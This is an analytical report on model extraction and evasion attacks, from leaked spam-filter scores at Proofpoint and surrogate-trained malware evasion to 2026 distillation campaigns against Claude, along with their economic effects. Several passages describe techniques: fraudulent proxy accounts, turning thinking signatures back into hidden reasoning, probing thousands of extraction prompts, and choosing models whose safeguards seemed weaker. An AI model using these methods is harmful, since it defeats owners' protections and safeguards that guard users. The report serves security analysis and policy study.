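An outsider doesn't normally see the headers of an email that arrives at another company. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how they could leak. If an attacker wrote to an address that didn't exist, the filter might score the message and pass it on to the company's mail server, which would then send back a bounce message containing the scores. The attacker could therefore use each bounced email as a query that returned a numerical score.

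Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, and gave several reasons why the attack would be hard to use in practice:

- It updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- The vast majority of customers also used a newer engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient.
- The score that the researchers had modelled was an intermediate one, which the product didn't use directly to block spam.
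- The copied engine only detected spam, and other parts of the product looked for viruses and malware.

The second reason is probably the strongest. If an email has to pass two engines and the attacker has copied only one, a good score from that engine isn't enough. The newer engine may also score email differently from one recipient to another.

The effect of the five-minute updates is harder to assess because Proofpoint didn't publish how much each one changed the scores. The updates could have been a serious obstacle to slow probing. But if most of them dealt with new spam campaigns and left the scores of ordinary words alone, a list of words that improve an email's score could have remained useful for much longer than five minutes.

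Proofpoint also acknowledged that the flaw affected every version of Email Protection. It recommended that customers reject emails to nonexistent addresses before they reach the internal mail server, and told them they could remove the scores from the headers without making the filter less effective. Without the scores, an attacker could still learn from whether an email arrives.

AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the attack worked against the live system. Neither AVID nor Proofpoint gives a success rate or says whether criminals used the method. The case shows that outsiders could copy part of a commercial filter from leaked scores, but the effect on customers is unknown.

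### How methods reach other attackers and products

Anyone who found the Proofpoint attack in AVID's database in 2023 could follow links to the conference slides, a video of the talk and the code. They would not have needed to repeat the original research, although the code's findings about particular words might have been out of date by then. These records don't show how many people used the information.

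*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses votes from Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The votes show that different jailbreaks became popular at different times in 2023. They are real data about interest, but the paper simulates daily use, assuming that novices choose among jailbreaks in proportion to their votes and that experienced users follow the latest ones.

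Anthropic reports that methods for breaking into computer systems with AI agents have spread faster. In November 2025, it described a suspected state-sponsored group whose agents carried out attacks largely on their own. By September 2026, it had seen the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals. Freely available software such as PentAGI now provides much of what such an attack needs. This is direct evidence that methods spread among attackers, but it covers only those Anthropic caught using its models, and their attacks didn't depend on copying a classifier.

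Gradient-based attacks are usually prepared on a copy of the model. Nasr and colleagues note that there are very few cases in which real attackers have used them against a production system. The usual explanation is that attackers have easier options, such as trying random changes until one works.

Knowledge of one product's weak points can also help against similar products. McFadden and colleagues measured this with seven malware detectors and three sets of features. The table compares two ways of attacking a new target. In the first, a policy can query the target up to 20 times. In the second, the attacker prepares disguised apps on the surrogate and sends them to the target unchanged.

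| Difference between surrogate and target | Policy | Prepared apps |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Design of the detector | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Features | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Design, features and training year | 73.0% | 41.3% |

Averaged over all combinations, the policy had a higher success rate than the prepared apps within three queries. The gap was widest for the detector that was hardest to evade. When everything differed between surrogate and target, the policy still evaded that detector 41.1% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the prepared apps. Sharing a trained policy or the code for one therefore helps other attackers more than sharing a collection of evasive files. These detectors came from research papers, so success rates may differ for commercial products, which often combine several methods.

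### The case for and against publication

Publishing a weak point informs attackers who didn't know about it, but it also informs the owner and everyone who relies on the product. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes the owner's problem. A company deploys a model that resists all the attacks the company knows of, and then a research group publishes a new one. The faster the company can update the model, the less time attackers have to exploit the weakness. Publication does the most harm if attackers hadn't already found the weakness and the owner can't repair it quickly.

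Nasr and colleagues got permission from the Gmail team before testing their attack on the live system, and worked with Google engineers on a defence. The new version of Magika scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. An attacker without the key can train models on files scrambled with other keys, but even an attacker with many such models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google deployed the defence before the paper came out. The researchers published the code for the defence but not for the attack, though universities can request the attack code.

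This case was unusually favourable because most of the researchers worked at Google and the others at Google DeepMind. Outside researchers may not be able to test a fix or make the owner install one. They may also need to publish enough detail for others to check their findings. Nasr and colleagues say their attack uses publicly available techniques, so withholding the code probably delays unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

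The Proofpoint disclosure was less orderly. The researchers gave their talk in 2019, while Proofpoint's advisory responded to the flaw's publication on 30 March 2020. Attackers could therefore have known about the method for at least three months before customers had this public advice on how to stop it. However, the advisory might never have appeared without the disclosure, and it told customers how to close a leak present in every version of the product.

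The public records also covered the attack more reliably than the fix. OpenCVE's page lists no solution or workaround from the vendor, although Proofpoint published its recommendations in 2020. AVID's entry links to the attack code but not to Proofpoint's advisory. Adding the missing links would help customers without giving attackers new information about how to copy the filter.

Google's decision to publish Magika raises a similar question about models. It gave attackers an exact copy of the model that Gmail was using, but it also let researchers study and improve a real security system. Nasr and colleagues favour openness and suggest a compromise in which the owner publishes one version of a model and uses another with a secret component. They tested how well this stops attacks prepared on the public version. However, an attacker who can send enough queries to the private version can still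 look for its weak points directly.

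## What have the copying campaigns against large language models shown?

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government accused several Chinese AI companies of training their language models on millions of answers from American models. The accusers report far more queries than any of the experiments on classifiers used. They have published a good deal about how the companies got the answers, but very little about how much the answers improved the companies' models.

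### What a copier wants from a language model

A spammer who copies a filter needs to reproduce its mistakes, but a company that copies a language model wants skills such as programming and has no use for the model's errors. If the company can test the model's answers, for example by running the code, it will discard the wrong ones before training, which makes the copy more accurate but less faithful to the original.

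The method is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, where the student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 70% chance of being "so", 20% of being "thus" and 10% of being "but". A student trained in the original way learns all three numbers. A chatbot's customer usually sees only the word that the model chose, so the copier trains the student to predict that word and then each word after it. Training reduces the sum

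−log p₁ − log p₂ − log p₃ − …

where p₁ is the probability that the student gives to the first word of the teacher's answer, p₂ the probability it gives to the second word after reading the first, and so on. Interconnects prefers to call this training on synthetic data.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the copiers wanted the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the working shows the copy how to reach it. Prompts from the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore asked Anthropic's model, Claude, to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step.

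DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Such grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which the copier's model learns from its own attempts. Suppose the model writes four answers to a programming task, and Claude gives them 9, 3, 2 and 2 points out of 10. The average is 4, so training makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. This training uses Claude's grades but none of Claude's own answers. A copier can also have the target write practice tasks and tests that check the solutions. The copier's model then learns from the test results instead of imitating the target's answers.

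Nobody in the dispute denies that distillation is an ordinary method. Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) describes how DeepSeek used answers from its own R1 model to train smaller models built on Qwen and Llama, published the results, and allowed others to distil R1 too. Anthropic objects to covert, unauthorised distillation on an industrial scale, usually carried out through accounts opened under false identities.

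### The accusations of 2026

In its first figures, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax. The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each. Spreading queries across many accounts makes limits on individual accounts much less effective. Even if each account were limited to 1,000 queries a day, 24,000 accounts could send the 20 million queries used in the largest image-classifier attack in less than a day.

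OpenAI and Google reported attacks in the same month. Google described one that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had used third-party routing services to hide while it collected outputs from OpenAI's models, according to a post on DEV Community, a site for programmers.

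The next accusation was against Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The campaign targeted software engineering and the ability to carry out long tasks independently, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

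In September, Anthropic reported more cases, involving seven Chinese laboratories. The table shows its new counts beside those from February. The counts cover periods of very different lengths, so the last column gives a rough daily average.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Daily average, September figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) | 1.6 million |
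| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

Alibaba's 151 million can't be added to the 28.8 million in the June letter, because the two periods overlap by five weeks. The February figures have no dates, so they can't be used to work out how fast the other campaigns grew. DeepSeek's increase was still large, from the smallest total in February to more than 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July.

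On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on the campaigns. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic's seven companies include all of these except StepFun, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime.

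### Queries from customers and answers from resellers

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories reached it through proxy services, which open accounts elsewhere and resell access. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Several laboratories also used their own customers' requests as inputs, which gave them the good supply that attackers on image classifiers had struggled to find. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from Kimi users to Claude through 5,380 accounts, showed the users Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with selected users who had connected its models to programming tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later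 replayed their sessions to Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one model to attract developers whose sessions it could reuse.

A laboratory would struggle to create better training material, because these tasks are real, numerous, and the kind of work people will pay for. The customers presumably didn't know that their code, and in some cases working passwords, had gone to a third company. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told the customers.

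林 distinguishes forwarding requests to Claude from distillation. Claude writes the forwarded answers, so their quality would disappear if Moonshot lost access, whereas a distilled model keeps what it has learned. Because an online service may be forwarding requests, judging a laboratory's progress by that service alone is risky, but anyone with enough hardware can run a published model without a connection to Claude.

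SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications, and used no fraudulent accounts of its own. A buyer of transcripts sends the target model no queries, so it isn't limited by a query budget and the model's owner sees no traffic from it. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect training data, because the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's. The inference is plausible but not strong, because a business that resells American models to people who can't buy them directly would offer much the same models.

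### The replies

The Chinese government rejected the agencies' advisory a day after its release. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment. When Bloomberg asked about Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not reply to an inquiry outside office hours, 林 reports.

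China's commerce ministry responded more fully in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a neutral and common practice and said some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies on these grounds.

The ministry's claim about American companies is true of at least one. Thinking Machines, a US laboratory, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 for others to use. The ministry defended distillation in general, which Anthropic and the US agencies also accept, but did not address the fraudulent accounts or the forwarded requests.

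The most specific reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, and concerned an earlier accusation. In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had covertly distilled American models, including Claude Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. Xian answered that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the accusation implied that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes researchers who called the accusation reckless and asked for evidence.

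Xian's sarcastic remark is a reason to doubt that Fable's answers shaped K3 from the start. But two weeks could be enough for a late round of fine-tuning on those answers, and Moonshot could also have been querying older Claude models for months.

### Checking the accusations

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In some cases, it says, other companies had seen the same actors. The metadata led to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, the timing of the queries fitted the company's published product plans. Traces like these are much better evidence than similar answers from two models, which could arise if both had learned from the same web pages.

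Only Anthropic has the logs, so outsiders can't check the matches or recount the exchanges. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the accused companies, and it used the February disclosure to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

The proxy networks also make Anthropic's totals for each laboratory less certain than its claims about which laboratories took part. One pool of accounts used by Alibaba had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well. A single well-documented trace can show that a laboratory took part, but dividing millions of exchanges among the customers of a shared network takes much more guesswork.

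AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that Chinese organisations were using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic ones. An earlier Reuters review covered more than 80 papers and patents in which Chinese military researchers trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). These documents are independent of Anthropic's logs and make a blanket denial hard to believe. However, they concern the practice in general and can't confirm how many exchanges a particular company collected or how it paid for its accounts.

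The joint advisory has problems with its dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out after both, beginning with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. Three of them came out after the period the agencies give, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

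The agencies probably meant later versions. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025 without changing their names, so a later V3 could have learned from GPT-5. But the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous, came out before most of the American models on the list, including GPT-5, so those models could not have contributed to its success.

The advisory's claim about Kimi K3 is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic writes that only one of its cases involved Fable, and the one it describes is an attempt that Zhipu abandoned. The agencies may know something that Anthropic left out, but the published evidence doesn't support their claim. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI released that model for anyone to download, so listing it isn't evidence of covert access.

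### How much of the progress comes from distillation?

The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI development, and they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale is evidence that the companies put effort into distillation, and Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first, which suggests that it valued the answers. But distillation could be useful to a company without being the main reason for its success.

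The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the laboratories benefited. An exchange may be a short question or a long programming session. Many of the counted exchanges also produced no new answers for a student model to imitate. Zhipu sent Claude over 3 million requests in ten days, mostly to clean up material Zhipu had already collected. But the counts also leave out whatever the laboratories bought from resellers.

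Measuring the benefit requires training the same model twice, with and without the target's answers. When Jagielski and colleagues did this with their ImageNet classifier, the target's answers added little to what public labels achieved. That result may not carry over to language models, because good worked answers are scarcer than labelled photographs. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in programming and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. This is the most relevant evidence on the accusers' side, but Anthropic gives no figures or description of the experiment. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector.

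Independent writers disagree about the size of the effect. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish what Chinese laboratories gain from domestic chips, talent and data from what they gain from the US through means including smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and distillation. They argue for acting on distillation first because its influence is "plausibly significant" and it is comparatively easy to stop, but they don't claim to have measured its effect.

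*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues, by contrast, that answers from a frontier model are far from the main driver of Chinese AI progress and that losing them wouldn't greatly hamper the laboratories, although they are a very efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects the loss to cause a temporary setback, which would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with their own data.

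A laboratory that lost access to Claude could also learn from another model. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best openly published models are now strong enough to learn from, so a copier doesn't need Claude or GPT. This weakens the argument that copiers depend on American companies, though perhaps less than it seems to. If an open model learned some of its skills from Claude, models trained on its outputs also benefit indirectly from Claude. The same would be true of Inkling, the American model that learned from Kimi, if Kimi had learned from Claude.

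Much of this disagreement is about what would happen if the copying stopped. Both sides can accept that distillation saves time. According to 林, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, told Bloomberg that it shortens a competitor's development. A laboratory that saves six months on a capability it would have developed anyway has gained something valuable, but it could have managed without distillation. The public evidence supports a gain of this kind, but not the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of what these companies do.

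It also does not support US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim, quoted by ABC News, that China "can never get ahead" because its companies distil American models. A student model that only imitates its teacher's text will struggle to surpass the teacher. But the copiers also collected grades and practice tasks, and a model that learns from tests of its own attempts can in principle find solutions its teacher would have missed.

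Kratsios made a more modest claim in an April 2026 memorandum. He wrote that the copies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026) but don't reproduce their full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). If he is right, comparisons based on popular tests overstate the copiers' progress.

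### Did the campaigns expose weak points in the originals?

The copiers found weak points, mainly in the measures meant to prevent copying. Claude's interface withholds the raw text of the model's reasoning. It returns a reference, which Anthropic calls a thinking signature, so that Claude can look up its earlier reasoning when the conversation continues. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another laboratory had Claude "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

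One laboratory searched systematically for such openings by sending more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, but some techniques worked, and the laboratory used those in a larger campaign. Sethi and Kantardzic's anchor-point attack follows the same order, exploring first and then exploiting what it finds, and it also works without a copy of the model.

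Zhipu also learned how several models' safeguards against misuse compared. It wanted training data on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and first tried to get it from Fable. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This practical ranking would also be useful to criminals, though Anthropic doesn't report that Zhipu shared it.

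Anthropic describes no distillation case in which a laboratory searched its copy for inputs that would get past the original's safeguards. RAND's idea that attackers could practice on a stolen model therefore remains a possibility, with no documented example among these cases.

Anthropic also warned that copied models lack safeguards and so could be misused. In February, it wrote that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep the original's protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. In September, it said that the safeguards do not transfer. It added that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning is useful in any subject.

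There is good reason to expect a copy to have weaker safeguards than the original. Millions of programming sessions will contain few refusals, so a student model trained on them has little opportunity to learn when to refuse. Some of the original's protections are also separate programs that screen requests, and training on answers cannot reproduce those. But "do not transfer" is probably too strong for the model's own habits, since the students in *Imprinting* could pick up their teacher's caution. The copier can also add its own safeguards, so whether a released copy is dangerous depends partly on what the copier does.

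A copy without safeguards would be a poor tool for finding holes in the original model's safeguards. An attacker who wants to know which requests get past Claude's refusals needs a surrogate that refuses the same requests Claude does. A model that has learned Claude's programming skills but answers every dangerous question can't show which of those questions Claude would mistakenly answer.

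## What does a firm lose in confidentiality, accuracy and revenue?

Copying a model can hurt its owner even if nobody uses the copy to attack the original. A company that distils a chatbot may take some of its customers without making the chatbot's answers worse. A spammer who copies a filter uses the copy to get more spam past the original, but takes no customers from the filter's maker. In its catalogue of attacks, AISI Japan counts a leaked model or leaked training data as a loss of confidentiality, and an error caused by evasion as a loss of integrity. How much money the owner loses depends on what customers and competitors do.

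### Facts that stay leaked

According to Oliynyk and colleagues, model stealing can reveal a model's behaviour, architecture, training settings and parameters. Replacing the model makes some of this knowledge obsolete. If the owner of the toy spam filter changes "sale" from 3 points to 1, a spammer who learned the old value now has the wrong number, but still knows that the filter adds up points for single words, as the new version probably does too. Architecture and training settings are likely to stay useful longer than parameters, because companies tend to build new models on what worked in the old ones.

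Leaked training data can stay sensitive for even longer. A hospital can retrain a diagnostic model without a patient's record, but that doesn't help the patient if someone has already extracted the record from the old model.

Someone copying a model can also obtain its training data without trying to. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that some language models can recite parts of their training data. A student model trained on their answers may therefore learn from that data too. The paper treats this as a commercial loss because good training examples are slow and expensive to collect.

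*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that a leak can also spread beyond the first copier, because other developers can freely distil the copier's model. The American company can close the first copier's accounts, but this doesn't stop the other developers, who don't need accounts with it.

The researchers who recovered the last layer of OpenAI's models saw no immediate practical use for it. The owner may still lose legal protection after such a leak. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the law protects models as trade secrets, and that a leaked secret no longer qualifies.

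### Accuracy on hostile inputs

The target's weights stay the same during an attack, but its accuracy can fall because the attacker sends different inputs.

Suppose a filter is 99% accurate on both legitimate and malicious inputs. If 100 of its 10,000 daily inputs are malicious, it normally lets one of those through. Once attackers learn to disguise their inputs, 93 get through, the same evasion rate that Sethi and Kantardzic achieved on network intrusions using a copied model.

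| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious inputs blocked | 99 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Legitimate inputs passed | 9,801 of 9,900 | 9,801 of 9,900 |
| Overall accuracy | 99% | 98.08% |
| Total inputs blocked | 198 | 106 |

The filter now misses nearly every attack, but its overall accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point because legitimate inputs outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1. A filter that let everything through would also be 99% accurate. The average of the accuracies on the two classes is more informative, since it falls from 99% to 53%.

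An owner who relies on a stored test set won't see even the small drop. The test set dates from before the attack and contains no disguised inputs, so the filter still scores 99% on it.

Live traffic can also mislead the owner. The number of blocked inputs falls from 198 to 106, which might look like a drop in attacks. Staff could check a random sample of the inputs that got through, but only 93 of those 9,894 are malicious, so a sample of 100 would contain fewer than one malicious input on average.

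The cost of errors can rise much more sharply than accuracy falls. If each missed attack costs $1,000 and each wrongly blocked input costs $10, the daily cost of errors rises from $1,990 to $93,990.

This example assumes that all the attackers know the weak point. If only a tenth of the malicious inputs came from attackers who knew it, and the rest were handled as before, the filter would still catch about 90 of the 100. The loss therefore depends on how many attackers know the weak point and on how well the evasion works.

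### Lost sales and unpaid development costs

Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a model. A copier makes a similar one for $10 million and takes customers who would have brought the company $30 million in profit. The company loses that $30 million. The $90 million the copier saved isn't part of the loss, because the company would have spent the $100 million whether or not anyone copied the model. Copying can also discourage the company from developing its next model if it expects to lose those profits again.

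The copier pays for queries, but the fees are small compared with the cost of developing a leading model. CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists an output price of $15 per million tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that price, the tokens would have cost between $2.25 million and $6 million. This is a rough guide, since prices differ between models and input tokens cost less. Taboga cites estimates of $79 million for the computing used to train GPT-4 and $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. CNAS concludes that helping a competitor costs a developer more than the copier's fees bring in.

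How much development the tokens replaced is much harder to estimate. CNAS compares them with the worked examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. An equal share of the tokens for each of the three accused companies would be about 8 to 21 times as large, not "orders of magnitude" larger, as CNAS writes. The shares were also far from equal, since DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

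Estimates of the total loss come mainly from people with an interest in the dispute. US officials put the loss at billions of dollars in profits a year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). Anthropic says distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. RAND, which isn't a party to the dispute, lists lost revenue, reputation and company value among the possible consequences of model extraction, but gives no amounts.

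Checking the officials' figure would require knowing how many of the copies' users would otherwise have paid an American company, and how good the copies would have been without the American answers. CNAS says outsiders can't test how good they would have been, because they have neither the Chinese companies' starting models nor their data. Even if outsiders had both, CNAS expects the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

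### What cheap rivals have done to sales

Economists have better data on cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This data is an imperfect substitute for evidence on copying, because nobody knows how much distillation contributed to these models. But customers who compare prices have little reason to care how a developer trained its model, so a cheap copy should affect sales in much the same way.

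A rival can cost the owner money even on customers who stay. Suppose a company has 100 customers who pay $10 each. A copy goes on sale for $4 and attracts 10 of them, and the company keeps the other 90 by cutting its price to $8. Its revenue falls from $1,000 to $720. Of that $280 loss, $100 comes from the customers who left and $180 from the discount. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports of this effect in China, where DeepSeek's prices have influenced what other companies charge since early 2025, even for customers who never switched.

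Prices have fallen a long way, and competition is only one reason. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, traces a 600-fold drop, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. Du dates the start of a competition-driven phase to May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 appeared at $0.14, but OpenAI launched GPT-4o that same month at $5, a sixth of GPT-4's original price. Du also attributes most of the fall in costs to better software and model design, so lower prices don't necessarily mean lower profits.

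Prices have fallen less for the most capable models. DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du takes the gap as evidence that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost, though that assumes DeepSeek could make a profit at $0.55. In the next quarter, Du's figure for the price of reasoning models was back up to $10.

Customers also seem slow to switch. *State of AI* (2026) found that among the many companies' models offered on OpenRouter, those priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. If this held for a single model, a company that cut its price by 10% would lose over 9% of its revenue, so it would have good reason not to match the price of a cheap copy. However, the figure comes from comparing different models, and better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which can hide the effect of price. *Market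 Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that use of open and closed models in one marketplace does shift with their relative prices and capabilities.

Closed-model companies could lose a lot of revenue if customers become more willing to switch. Nagle and Yue found, according to MIT Sloan, that open models achieved about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, yet closed models still accounted for nearly 80% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter. They estimated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by moving to open models wherever it made sense. Most of that would presumably be revenue lost by closed-model companies. The usage figures date from 2025, and open models have since become more popular.

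### Why the original can keep its customers

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model it allegedly distilled from Claude Fable 5. The change in market prices gives an idea of how investors judged the threat. Taboga found that futures tied to Anthropic's value fell by 1.8% after the release and those tied to OpenAI's by 5%. Shares in two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 35.1% and 17.1%.

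This suggests that investors expected K3 to take more business from other makers of cheaper models than from Anthropic. Taboga warns against attributing these movements to K3 alone, because they coincided with company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. The futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where prices may be less reliable.

K3 also saved customers less than its per-token price suggested. It cost 70% less per token than Fable, but it used so many more tokens that running a standard set of tests cost only 57% less. It was also less than half as fast as Fable at producing tokens. After the release, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't meet demand. Even if a firm can copy a model's skills through queries, it still needs enough computers to serve its customers.

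Taboga expects established companies to keep many customers because they sell the model as part of a larger product, have contracts that customers trust, and are inconvenient to leave. In the eighteen months after R1's release, use of Chinese and open-weight models rose sharply, but use of closed models also grew. A small company that sells only a model has less protection against losing customers.

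### The cost of defending the model

Retraining takes analysts' time even when the computing costs little. In McFadden and colleagues' experiments with malware detectors, the owner retrained each month on 400 newly labelled apps. If an analyst needed 15 minutes per app, the labelling would take 100 hours a month. An owner would do much of this anyway to keep up with ordinary changes in the data, so the attack adds only the extra work of finding and labelling disguised malware.

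Monitoring customers can drive some of them away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Michigan Public (2026) that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Suppose 1,000 of a company's million accounts belong to copiers, and a detector classifies 99% of each group correctly. It flags 990 copiers and 9,990 honest customers. If the company bans every flagged account, it loses about ten honest customers for each copier it removes.

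CNAS notes that many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning from copiers, which keeps honest customers from using it to check answers too. Hiding the reasoning can also give a competitor a selling point. R1, for example, showed its reasoning when few other models did.

### Who gains from copying

Some sales of a copy take no revenue from the original's owner. For example, a customer in China who chooses Moonshot's Kimi couldn't have bought Claude from Anthropic. Moonshot and Anthropic do compete elsewhere. Michigan Public reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its latest product on an open model from Moonshot. But this may not have lost Anthropic a sale, since Anysphere might otherwise have chosen another open model.

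A copy also falls behind when the original improves, unless the copier keeps collecting answers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports the writer Kevin Xu's argument that this may suit the leading companies, because Chinese laboratories that rely on distillation may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. The argument holds only if copying replaces the laboratories' own research. But Taboga attributes the low cost of DeepSeek's R1 to its architecture, its training method and good engineering, so DeepSeek at least seems to have both copied and done its own research.

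Customers gain when copying lowers prices. In the example with 100 customers, the 90 who stayed save the $180 that the company loses from the discount. American Action Forum, a US think tank, expects distillation to reduce development costs and increase competition. It also expects some businesses to find cheaper models good enough.

Researchers and smaller companies benefit too. Interconnects reports that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models were largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Allen Institute for AI used both open and closed models to train its Olmo models. It predicts that US restrictions on the Chinese models would hurt academics and small companies most, because they have no immediate replacement. Larger companies also learn from competitors. Elon Musk said in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology.

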